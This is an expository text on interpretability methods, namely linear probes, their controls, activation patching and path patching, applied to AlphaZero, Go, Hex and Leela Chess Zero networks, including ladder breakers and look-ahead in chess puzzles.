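The researchers fitted a probe for each concept at each of AlphaZero's 20 layers, using versions of the network saved at different points in its million training steps. For many concepts, the probes' scores stayed low at all layers until about 32,000 steps. After that, they rose quickly over the early layers and levelled off by about layer 10. From 64,000 steps onwards, the probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation reached an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers. AlphaZero's play improved sharply in the same period, and the version from 32,000 steps won all 100 of its games against the version from 16,000.

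The rise across layers is partly due to the convolutional design. Early layers can represent only short-range captures, because a bishop's attack on a distant queen can't show up until information has travelled between their squares. The score for a threat of checkmate kept rising through the whole network. Because this concept concerns the opponent's possible next move, McGrath and colleagues took this as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead.

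Other concepts were easiest to read in early layers and became harder to read in later ones. These include Stockfish's scores for threats and for imbalance, which compares the two sides' combinations of pieces. Later layers may use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. A few concepts were never readable, such as the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as their bishop. A probe could read each side's total material from the raw input, so a high probe score for material is not evidence of what the network computes.

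A probe's errors can also be informative. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the layer 10 probe was furthest from Stockfish's evaluation. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't have to account for an imminent capture, because Stockfish's search plays out exchanges before evaluating the result. AlphaZero's search has no such step, so its network has to account for the capture. The probe was trained to predict Stockfish's score, but the activations seem to have represented a slightly different quantity.

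AlphaZero's weights are not public. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated the concept probing on large open-source chess networks and obtained similar results.

### Go concepts from human comments

Some concepts are hard to define by a rule, such as *sente*, the Go term for having the initiative. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) labelled positions using people's written comments. They collected 9,524 full-size games, with 458,182 comments in total, from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games. A position counted as a positive example of *sente* if its comment contained the word. They did this for 30 common Go terms, and for 60 ordinary English words as a control.

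They probed two policy networks, one trained to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and the other, ELF OpenGo, trained by self-play. They measured each probe's AUC, which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random position whose comment contains the word than to a random position whose comment doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Word | Rough meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
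|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko | Repetitive capture sequence | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Sente | Initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Up | Towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Go terms were significantly easier to predict than ordinary words, and easier to predict from the imitation network than from an untrained copy of it. But the ordinary word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most of the Go terms. Tomlin and colleagues suspect that reviewers tend to use such words when they discuss particular Go concepts. This would explain why the probe can predict "opponents" even though the network presumably has no representation of the word.

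Tomlin and colleagues also wrote rules for four patterns: cuts, eyes, ladders and walls. Probes for these patterns averaged 0.96 and 0.98 on the two networks and worked best in early layers. Probes for the comment words averaged only 0.68 and 0.70 and worked best in later layers, which Tomlin and colleagues attribute to the more abstract ideas in the comments. The lower scores partly reflect noisy labels. Reviewers often leave out an atari that both players can see, and they mention patterns that never occurred in the game. A probe for "atari" may therefore respond more to whatever makes a threat worth mentioning than to the threat itself.

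### Hex: reading a concept and using it

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested both whether a probe can read a concept from a network and whether the network uses it. They studied an AlphaZero-style agent that plays Hex on a 9 × 9 board. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on six-sided cells, and the first to connect their two edges of the board with an unbroken chain wins. Pieces never move once placed. The agent's main network had eight layers of 512 units and received the board as a plain list of cells, so it had to learn which cells are neighbours.

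The nine concepts come from guides for Hex players. Seven help a player connect pieces or stop the opponent from doing so: the bridge, crescent, trapezoid and span in the interior of the board, templates for reaching an edge, and two kinds of ladder. In the simplest, the bridge, two pieces have two empty cells between them, and if the opponent takes one, the player connects through the other. The other two concepts are types of cell that nobody should fill: a dead cell, which cannot affect the result whichever player takes it, and a captured cell, which effectively belongs to one player already.

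For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards, about 2,000 for training and 500 for testing. For positive examples, they placed the pattern somewhere on an empty board and added random enemy pieces. For negative examples, they scattered the pattern's pieces at random, so a probe couldn't succeed by counting pieces. They made a short-term version of each concept, in which chains connect the pattern to the edges of the board, so using it wins the game, and a long-term version, in which the pattern stands alone and using it helps but doesn't yet win.

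As a control, they moved the contents of every cell to another, randomly chosen cell, in a consistent way, and fitted new probes to the network's activations on these shuffled boards. The score they report is the selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real boards} - \text{accuracy on shuffled boards}$$

The shuffled boards contain the same information, but their patterns have no meaning in Hex. On the raw input, a linear probe should do equally well on real and shuffled boards, because it gives each cell its own weight and the order of the cells makes no difference. Positive selectivity in a later layer therefore suggests that the network processes real Hex patterns differently from shuffled ones. However, the shuffled boards differ from the training boards in other ways, which could also lower the control accuracy.

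Selectivity was high for short-term concepts and slightly lower for long-term ones. It was also lower for dead and captured cells. It was low for ladders, which occur along the edges in few configurations, so even the control probes may detect them easily. Probes detected short-term concepts best in the final layers and long-term concepts best in the middle layers, and smaller networks showed the same pattern. Lovering and colleagues offer two explanations, which they did not test. Recognising a short-term concept requires information from the whole board, which may take more layers to combine. Short-term concepts also directly affect the next move, which the network computes at the end.

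To test whether the agent used a concept, Lovering and colleagues built 100 boards per concept on which the agent had to use the concept or lose. In the bridge test, the opponent plays into one of the bridge's two empty cells, and the agent must reply in the other. The boards had to require the concept because the agent's training rewards winning but not winning quickly. In one position that it had already won, the agent made unnecessary moves in 49 of 100 continuations. A test that expected the fastest win would have counted these continuations as failures to understand the concept.

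By the end of training, the agent could use all seven connection and ladder concepts to win. It did worse with dead and captured cells, filling useless cells in 25 percent of those tests. Performance on the forced-win tests began to improve before the probes' accuracy did, and the agent passed more tests with search than with the policy alone. Lovering and colleagues suggest that search finds a concept first and the network later learns it from the search results.

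Good scores on both tests don't show that the agent's use of a concept depends on the network recognising it. Lovering and colleagues write that "we do not run a counterfactual study", and they did not check whether the agent fails to use a concept on the boards where the network fails to recognise it. An agent might also pass the forced-win tests by following a more general rule, since in every one the opponent is about to complete a winning chain and the agent has to interrupt it.

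### Why high accuracy does not show use

A probe may be accurate because it computes the concept on its own, detects something correlated with the concept, or reads a representation of the concept that the network never uses. Each control can rule out only some of these explanations.

| Check | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Probe the raw input | The concept was already easy to read from the board |
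| Probe an untrained network | Random weights would make the concept just as readable |
| Give recurring items fixed random labels | The probe succeeds by memorising |
| Match the examples on another property | That property explains the score |
| Edit the activations | The information has no effect on the output |

Memorisation is a serious problem for more complex probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced selectivity in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They fitted probes that read a word's part of speech from a language model. For the control, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The two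 were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have reached most of its score by memorising.

McGrath and colleagues used random labels as a different kind of control. They gave every position its own random number, so nothing a probe learned from the training positions could help it on the test positions. A score of zero confirms that overfitting doesn't raise the test score, but it doesn't measure how much the probe could compute by itself. To rule out that the probe is computing the concept, they have to rely on its simplicity and on the comparisons with the input and the untrained network.

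Testing on new positions doesn't help with correlated concepts either, because they are usually correlated there too. Researchers who suspect that a probe is detecting a particular correlated property can control for that property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a language model's written reasoning lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting where they came from. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels they had shuffled among activations from the same point in the reasoning. The real probes did better, so they were detecting more than an activation's place in the reasoning. For chess, one could shuffle the labels among positions with the same material.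 Sandmann and colleagues ran a related test of whether their chess concepts merely marked captures or checks.

Researchers can also test a probe where the usual correlations are weaker. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) fitted probes for six strategic concepts on ordinary positions and tested them on Chess960, a variant that randomises the starting squares of the pieces behind the pawns. The accuracy of their best type of probe fell by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the concept. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. But the probes may have learned correlations that hold in ordinary positions and fail in Chess960, even if the network represents the concepts in the same way in both games.

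None of these controls can show that later layers use the information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that, in language models, probes for properties such as verb tense were about equally accurate whether or not the model's task required the property. Accuracy can also fail to show which layer matters. In one model studied in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe scored 100 percent at all 32 layers, while the causal effect was concentrated at layer 5. A model can also have information that it does not use. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on a model's last layer found the right answer to 73.9 percent of the questions the model got wrong.

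Only an edit can show whether the network uses a concept. Ablating the direction given by the probe's weights is the simplest such edit, but the result is hard to interpret. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows that, in a language model, the features most closely aligned with a probe need not be the ones that drive the output. If the ablation has no effect, the network may still be using the concept through other directions, and *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that ablating a single direction does not test whether the concept is necessary. Fitting a new probe after the ablation shows whether the concept can still be decoded.

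Changing the board instead raises other problems, because chess concepts depend on one another. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its king from an attacking piece. Moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check, so one can't change only whether the queen can be captured. Editing activations avoids this problem, but McGrath and colleagues warn that it may push the network far outside its normal range and make the later computation incoherent. Copying activations from a second real position reduces this risk, because the network produced those values during normal play.

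## Swapping activations between two positions: ladders in Go

Activation patching works best with two positions that differ in one respect and lead the network to different moves. Ladders in Go provide such pairs, because a single distant stone can decide whether a ladder works. In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du used these pairs to find where the 40-layer version of Leela Zero represents that stone.

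### Ladders and ladder breakers

Go players take turns placing stones on the points of the board. A stone's liberties are the empty points directly next to it, and connected stones of the same colour form a group and share their liberties. When a group has no liberties left, the opponent captures it. If a group has only one liberty, the opponent can capture it on the next move, so its owner usually has to extend it at once.

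A ladder is a series of such threats. In the diagram, A marks the attacker's stones and D marks one of the defender's stones. The attacker plays the odd-numbered moves.

```
.  .  .  .  .  *
.  .  7  .  .  .
.  3  6  8  9  .
A  2  4  5  .  .
A  D  1  .  .  .
.  A  .  .  .  .
```

Move 1 leaves the defender's stone with one liberty. Extending to 2 gives it two, and move 3 takes one of them away again. The staircase continues across the board until it reaches the edge, where the defender runs out of liberties and loses all the stones in the staircase. But if the defender already has a stone at the asterisk, called a ladder breaker, the staircase connects to it and the defender escapes. Starting the ladder is usually a mistake when there is a ladder breaker.

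Beginners learn this quickly, but many Go programs, from AlphaGo to the current program KataGo, have relied on separate code to work out ladders. Leela Zero has no such code. *How LZ reads out ladders*, by the amateur player xela, compares seven versions of it. In a position where the ladder worked, the smallest version, with 5 layers, gave the ladder move 28 percent, and a 40-layer version gave it 97 percent. In a position with a breaker, versions with 10, 15 and 20 layers got the answer wrong even with search, while the 40-layer version got it right without reading out the ladder.

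Another player in the thread suspected that the network might have learned only that a stone in the far corner favours the defender. To test this, the player proposed moving the stone one point at a time until it no longer broke the ladder, and checking whether the network's choice changed at the same point.

### Fifty matched pairs

Du generated 50 pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair contain the same ladder, with Black attacking and about to move, and one of them also contains a breaker. The positions of the ladder and the breaker vary from pair to pair. The number of moves already played in the ladder also varies, but Du used only two values because the network did much worse on shorter and longer ladders. The results therefore cover only ladders that the network handles well, and all of them run from the upper right to the lower left.

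Du measured the log probability of the move that continues the ladder. It averages −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, equivalent to probabilities of 39.7 and 3.4 percent. These percentages are geometric means because Du averaged the logarithms, and the arithmetic means would be somewhat higher.

Du copied activations from the board with the breaker into a run on the board without it. If $\ell$ stands for the log probability of the ladder move, the recovery is

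$$R = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{no breaker}}}{\ell_{\text{breaker}} - \ell_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

A recovery of 0 percent means the patch had no effect, and 100 percent means it lowered the move's log probability as much as a real breaker does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that values can fall outside this range, because a patch can overshoot or push the output the other way.

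### One channel in the first five layers

For a single channel, the experiment goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the board with the breaker and save the channel's grid of 19 × 19 activations at each of layers 0 to 4.
2. Run the network on the matching board without the breaker, replacing the same channel's activations at those layers with the saved ones.
3. Let layers 5 to 39 run normally.
4. Record the log probability of the ladder move and calculate the recovery.

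Channel 118 gave a recovery of 79.9 percent. Applied to the averages, this means a log probability of

$$-0.925 + 0.799 \times (-3.375 + 0.925) \approx -2.88$$

or 5.6 percent. The patch thus takes the ladder move from 39.7 percent most of the way to the 3.4 percent it has with a real breaker, although the board has no breaker on it. It replaces 5 × 361 = 1,805 numbers, which is one in 256 of the activations in those layers.

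The runner-up, channel 244, had a recovery of 15.7 percent, which would leave the move at about 27 percent. The gap between the top two channels serves as a control, because many channels would have scored highly if inserting activations from another position were enough to disrupt the ladder move.

Inserting channel 118 from the breaker board is equivalent to running the breaker board and replacing everything else in the early layers with values from the other board. Replacing activations with those from another input to remove the information they carry is called resampling ablation. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* turns it into a general test of explanations. Researchers state which parts of a network matter for a behaviour and what those parts represent, make every replacement that should make no difference if the explanation is correct, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.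 Redwood Research prefers resampling to setting activations to zero or to their average, because resampled activations keep the variation that later layers normally receive and lose only their connection to the current input.

Du tested the hypothesis that channel 118 alone carries the information about the breaker out of the first five layers. This hypothesis accounts for 79.9 percent of the effect. The replacement values come from the matching board rather than a random one, so the ladder stays in place.

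### Separating the paths through the network

Patching a channel affects everything that later layers compute from it. Path patching, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced in a study of GPT-2, changes the input to only one later component. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended the method to any set of paths from input to output.

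The method is easiest to apply when every layer adds its result to the residual stream. In Leela Zero a ReLU follows each addition, so Du rewrote the layers. If $\mathbf{z}$ is what enters a layer and $g$ stands for its convolutions, the rewritten layer is

$$f(\mathbf{z}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{z} + g(\mathbf{z})) - \mathbf{z}$$

Adding $f(\mathbf{z})$ to $\mathbf{z}$ gives the original result, so the network's output stays the same. For example, if an activation is 3 and the convolutions add −5, the ReLU turns the sum, −2, into 0, so $f$ is 0 − 3 = −3. Wherever the ReLU changes nothing, $f$ equals $g$.

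Two rewritten layers turn an input $x$ into

$$x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big)$$

The input appears four times, once for each path: around both layers, through layer 0 only, through layer 1 only, and through both. Path patching takes some of these copies from the second board and the rest from the first.

Suppose that $f_0$ doubles its input and $f_1$ squares its input, and that $x$ is 1 on the first board and 0 on the second. The output on the first board is 1 + 2 + 9 = 12. Ordinary patching of layer 0 replaces its output of 2 with 0 everywhere, which gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, a drop of 10. Replacing it only on the direct path to the output gives 1 + 0 + 9 = 10, a drop of 2. Replacing it only where it enters layer 1 gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, a drop of 8. Most of layer 0's effect therefore passes through layer 1. Each extra layer doubles the number of paths, and a network with 40 layers has about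 a trillion, so researchers test groups of paths.

Layers before layer 10 had almost no direct effect on the ladder move, and the direct effect generally grew towards the output. A few late layers instead reduced the network's confidence in the ladder move when there was no breaker. Du suggests they may prevent overconfidence, but this is untested. When Du included indirect paths, the first five or so layers had a very large effect, which led Du to examine them. They seem to compute something that the later layers use.

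Path patching was less successful at explaining how channel 118 gets its values. Working backwards, Du identified 154 earlier channels that matter for it: 41 in layer 0, 58 in layer 1, 37 in layer 2 and 18 in layer 3. Together they recover only 31.5 percent, about two fifths of what patching channel 118 itself recovers. That would leave the ladder move at about 18 percent instead of 6. The 154 are already 15 percent of the channels in those layers, so a fuller account would be long and hard to interpret.

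The later part of the computation is also spread out. When Du patched each of the 256 channels in turn at every layer, 104 had a recovery below 1 percent and the other 152 had larger effects. Du decided against mapping the whole computation, which would have meant choosing among 10,240 combinations of layer and channel, compared with 156 components in the GPT-2 study that introduced path patching.

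### What channel 118 represents

Du's claim that the network "pretty much records its judgement of the ladder in a single feature" is too broad, although the patching result seems to support it. When Du moved one of the black stones so that the board no longer contained a ladder, the policy changed completely, but the activations of channel 118 looked almost the same. If the channel recorded the network's judgement of the ladder, its activations should have changed too.

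The patching experiment could not have revealed this, because all 100 boards contained a ladder. The boards in each pair differed only in the breaker, so the experiment could detect only the parts of the network that respond to the breaker. Some other part must recognise the ladder, and later layers must combine the two pieces of information.

Du's name for the channel, the "breaker indicator", is more accurate, but it may still be too broad. The boards in a pair differ by a whole stone, so the channel might respond to any defending stone in roughly the right direction, whether or not it would stop the ladder. The test from the Go forum would help too. If channel 118 represents breakers, its values should change sharply when the stone moves off the ladder's path.

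Channel 118 also covers only one of the four diagonal directions. Convolutions do not automatically recognise a pattern after a rotation, so the network has to learn each direction separately. It handles all four about equally well. In follow-up work, Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman found a similar channel for each of the other directions, also in the early layers and with a large effect. This makes it unlikely that channel 118 is an accident of one dataset, but it also means the network has no single representation of a ladder breaker.

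Du concluded that Leela Zero judges ladders by simple heuristics and does not search through the moves internally. The main evidence is that the judgement forms early. On Du's example board, information about the breaker needs at least four layers to reach the ladder move, and the values of channel 118 differ strongly between the two boards by layer 4. The judgement cannot form this early for every ladder. In xela's position with a breaker, the nearest breaking stone is 12 points from the ladder move, so information about it needs at least six layers to get there. For long ladders, later layers must carry the information further or compute part of the judgement.

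### Choosing the pair of positions

Every patching experiment involves similar choices, starting with the pair. Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to keep track of which properties differ between the two inputs, since a patch can trace only those. Different second boards would answer different questions about the same ladder:

| First board | Second board | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
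| Ladder, no breaker | Same ladder with a breaker | Any effect of the extra stone |
| Ladder with a stone just off its path | Same ladder with the stone on its path | Whether the stone blocks the ladder |
| Ladder, no breaker | One attacking stone moved, so no ladder | How the network recognises a ladder |
| Ladder, no breaker | Unrelated position | Everything that affects the move |

Du's experiment is the first of these. A narrow pair helps identify what a component responds to, but it hides whatever the boards have in common. A broad pair reveals more components but makes it harder to tell what each one does.

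Some researchers add random noise to the first input instead of choosing a second one, but this can distort the result. In tests on a version of GPT-2, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* found that noise made the most important layers stand out two to five times as much as a real second input did. The paper suggests that noise may disrupt the network's normal workings as well as remove information.

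### Choosing the direction

Du inserted channel 118's activations from the board with the breaker into the run on the board without it. This tests whether the channel is sufficient to make the network treat the ladder as broken, but not whether it is necessary. To test necessity, one would run the board with the breaker, insert the channel's activations from the board without it, and see whether the ladder move's probability returns to 39.7 percent. If several other channels also represent the breaker, the probability might hardly rise.

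Let $Y(x, m)$ be the log probability on board $x$ when the channel's activations come from board $m$, with $b$ for the board with the breaker and $n$ for the board without it. The two effects are

$$\text{inserting} = Y(n, b) - Y(n, n), \qquad \text{removing} = Y(b, b) - Y(b, n)$$

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the two an interaction effect, because it measures how much the component's influence depends on the rest of the network. In GPT-2, inserting one attention unit's activations raised the logit difference between the right and wrong answers by 2.575, but removing them lowered it by only 0.294. A researcher who tested only removal would have ranked this unit twelfth in importance instead of first.

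Testing only insertion can mislead in the opposite way when later layers need two components at once. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the interaction shrinks as the two sets of activations become more alike. Pairs of boards that differ by one stone are therefore a good choice, although one stone can still change many activations.

### Choosing the measure

Different measures would also have given different recoveries. The table converts Du's average log probabilities into two other measures.

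| Measure | Channel 118 | Channel 244 |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability | 79.9% | 15.7% |
| Log-odds | 82% | 20% |
| Probability | 94% | 35% |

Measured by probability, channel 118 seems to explain nearly everything, and the runner-up seems more than twice as important as it does when measured by log probability. This is because a fall from 39.7 to 27 percent covers much of the available range in probability but is a small step on a logarithmic scale.

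Log probability, like probability, falls when other moves become more likely. Suppose a patch broke the network so that all 362 moves became equally likely. The ladder move would then have a log probability of −5.89, and the formula would give a recovery of 203 percent. So a high recovery is convincing only if the network otherwise behaves as it does with a breaker. One could check this by comparing the whole patched policy with the policy on the breaker board.

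Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the logit difference most, but it requires choosing one alternative move, and a player who gives up on a ladder often has several good ones. It can also mislead if a patch only lowers the alternative's logit. They recommend calculating several measures and looking at where the results differ.

### Choosing the size of the patch

Replacing all 256 channels after a layer would always give 100 percent recovery, because the later layers have no other input, so the result would not show where the relevant information is. Replacing one channel at one layer is more precise, but it may have little effect if other layers supply the same information again.

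Du's patch covers one channel at five layers, so the 79.9 percent is the result for all five layers together. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* found that patching several neighbouring layers at once typically produced a peak at least 20 percent higher than the sum of their separate effects. The paper recommends trying single layers first.

The effects of patches can also partly cancel. In GPT-2, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of the 26 attention units that earlier work had identified as responsible for a task lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing all 144 units lowered it by only 3.68, because the other 118 push towards the wrong answer once the 26 are replaced. Adding up the effects of separate patches would not have predicted the combined effect.

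A small patch can also create a combination of activations that no real position produces. In Du's patched run, channel 118 has the values for a board with a breaker, while the other 255 channels start with the values for a board without one. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) showed that such a mismatch can produce the expected answer through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Liu and Chen planted such pathways in language models to see whether existing checks would detect them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful edits depended on individual units with values outside their normal range. But their checks were unreliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, as could be true of Du's patched run.

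## Finding and disturbing planned moves in chess and Sokoban

A planned move, unlike a ladder breaker, is not yet on the board when the network chooses its current move. If a policy network chooses a sacrifice because it leads to checkmate two moves later, some of its activations should represent the mating move, and changing those activations should make the sacrifice less likely. Jenner and colleagues tested this in Leela Chess Zero. Two other groups tested it in networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and they also made those networks follow a different plan.

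Look-ahead here means that the network internally represents later moves and uses them to choose its current move. In an account of the project, Jenner distinguishes look-ahead from search, which would also require the network to compare several lines of play.

### Puzzles that call for look-ahead

A network could find many good chess moves by rules of thumb, such as attacking the king and queen at once with a knight, without representing what happens afterwards. Jenner and colleagues therefore wanted positions where such rules fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a record of the best play for both sides. They count each player's turn as a separate move, so the solver plays the first and third moves and the opponent plays the second.

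To select puzzles, they used a much weaker Leela network with only 390,000 weights. They kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

- The weak network gives each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10 percent.
- The strong network gives each of those moves at least 50 percent.
- The weak network gives the opponent's reply at least 50 percent, so the reply is easy to foresee.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5 percent. The researchers needed the second condition because a puzzle has only one right line and many wrong ones, so if the strong network failed a puzzle, they wouldn't know which future moves to look for.

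Patching also requires a second position for each puzzle. A program generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept those that lowered the strong network's probability for the winning move below 10 percent but reduced the weak network's log-odds for that move by no more than 0.2. From these it chose the one that changed the weak network's policy least. The changes that pass this filter tend to spoil the winning move for a less obvious reason. An enemy pawn attacking the square where the winning move lands would usually be rejected, because even the weak network responds to it.

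Leela's input normally includes the seven preceding positions, and altering a whole history consistently would have been difficult. The researchers therefore trained the strong network a little further until it played as well without the history as it had with it.

### A knight sacrifice, move by move

In the puzzle that Jenner and colleagues use as their example, White wins in three moves:

1. White moves a knight to g6, giving check to the king on h8.
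2. Black has to capture the knight with the h-pawn, which opens the h-file.
3. White moves a rook from d4 to h4, giving checkmate.

The altered position differs from the original on h6, a square between h4 and the king. The researchers patched activations from the altered position into the network's run on the original, one square and one layer at a time.

In an early layer, patching h6 had the largest effect, because the two inputs differ only there. In a late layer, patching g6 had the largest effect, because the knight lands there and the policy head uses that square to score the move. But in the middle layers, patching h4 had the largest effect, even though no piece moves there until the third move.

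The same pattern held on average over all the puzzles. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88, enough to reduce its probability from 50 percent to 13. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move. These maximums averaged 0.55, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50 percent to 37. This comparison is demanding because the researchers picked the most influential of about 61 squares after the fact, while the third move's square was fixed in advance.

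The landing square of the second move had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's reply may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse.

### From the third move back to the first

Information on h4 can affect the knight move only if attention carries it to g6 or the knight's starting square. Each attention head computes a weight for every pair of squares, which sets how much information passes from one to the other. With 64 squares, each head has 4,096 weights. Leela has 24 heads in each of its 15 layers.

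When Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each head in turn, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8 percent of puzzles, its largest weight carried information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first, which in the example is from h4 to g6.

Setting this weight to zero lowered the right move's log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 takes a move's probability from 50 percent to 18 percent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights in total. In most puzzles the drop was smaller, so the information must also travel by other routes or matter less there.

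Other heads link squares according to how pieces move. The researchers identified 22 heads whose weights mostly link squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could help the network work out what the rook attacks from there. To test this, the researchers took the heads for the piece making the third move and blocked all information leaving its landing square, except to the square the piece comes from, so the network could still represent the move itself. They used puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move, so the move had consequences to analyse. In 60 percent of these puzzles, the right move's log-odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

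### Reading the third move with a probe

The third experiment tested whether the third move can be read from the activations. A probe that examines each square separately would have to recognise the landing square without knowing what the first move is. Jenner and colleagues instead modelled their probe on L12H12, so it compares two squares. If $t_1$ is the landing square of the first move and $\mathbf{h}_y$ stands for the activations of square $y$, the probability that the third move lands on $y$ is

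$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left(\mathbf{h}_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, \mathbf{h}_{t_1}\right)$$

The matrices $U$ and $V$ each reduce the 768 activations of a square to 32 numbers. The probe multiplies the two sets of 32 and adds up the products to give each square a score. A second probe of the same kind finds the square the piece comes from.

The researchers trained the probes on 70 percent of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Applied after layer 12, the first probe identified the landing square of the third move with 92 percent accuracy. On a copy of Leela with random weights, its accuracy was 15 percent, compared with under 2 percent for guessing among 64 squares. Training the probe can therefore produce some accuracy without Leela's learned weights, but most of it comes from what Leela has learned. The selection of puzzles also raises accuracy, because the opponent's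 reply is nearly forced and Leela would find the third move if the game got that far.

### Sacrifices and other kinds of puzzle

In 83 percent of the selected puzzles, the first and second moves land on the same square, compared with 47 percent of the original 900,000. Usually the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it, as on g6. The effects are generally much stronger in these same-square puzzles than in the others. When the first two moves land on different squares, zeroing the single weight in L12H12 has less effect than zeroing the other 4,095, so the clearest evidence for this head comes from sacrifices. Jenner also says that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions.

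*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied the same network and sorted puzzles by where the moves land. Each move gets a digit, and moves that land on the same square share a digit. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares.

This notation also covers longer lines. Cruz patched the landing square of the solver's fifth move and found that, as with the third move, the patch's effect depended on how that move related to the two before it.

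| The last three moves | Third move | Fifth move | Effect of patching the last landing square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent lands on the solver's square, solver then moves elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
| All three land on different squares | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
| Solver lands on the square the opponent has just moved to | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

L12H12 also seems to carry information from the fifth move to the first, so the network appears to use some of the same components at different distances. Cruz studied seventh moves in about 2,200 longer puzzles. Patching had only a small effect on these, and a probe did only slightly better than on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of what the network can represent.

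L12H12 has more influence when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, has more influence when it doesn't. Probes found the opponent's moves with high accuracy, but patching the squares where those moves land showed no strong direct effect. As with the probes for chess concepts, it is unclear whether the network uses this information.

Cruz also looked for alternative lines, using puzzles where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent. Both lines needed clear continuations, and they could not share landing squares that could confound the results. Only 609 of about four million puzzles qualified. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the log-odds of the first move in the other line.

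Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers several lines. The result suggests that both lines are present in the activations, which goes beyond what Jenner and colleagues tested, but it doesn't show that the network compares them. Disturbing one line lowers the logit of its first move, and softmax then automatically raises the probability of the other move. L12H12 seemed to carry information within each line but not between them, which fits this simpler explanation.

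### Look-ahead or pattern recognition

p.b., a critic on the forum LessWrong, proposed another explanation for the chess results. Leela may have learned patterns that span several moves. In the example, it could have learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, another white piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training it would learn exceptions, such as that the sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 to block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4.

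A network like this would also need information about whether the rook can use h4. Patching h4 would remove that information and lower the probability of the knight move, as Jenner and colleagues found. In p.b.'s view, the methods cannot distinguish between the two explanations even in principle, because they can show that the information is there but not how the network arrived at it. The two kinds of network would behave differently on unfamiliar positions. If no training game had featured a bishop blocking this mate, a network that relies on patterns would miss the block, while one that works through the moves would find it.

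Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary. At one extreme, a network could memorise the pattern for these exact squares. It could also learn a version that works equally well on the other side of the board, or the more general fact that the h-pawn cannot safely leave its file. Further generalisation would eventually produce a general algorithm. Jenner places Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because it uses the same attention heads in a broad range of positions. p.b. disagrees and still considers a broad pattern to be a pattern.

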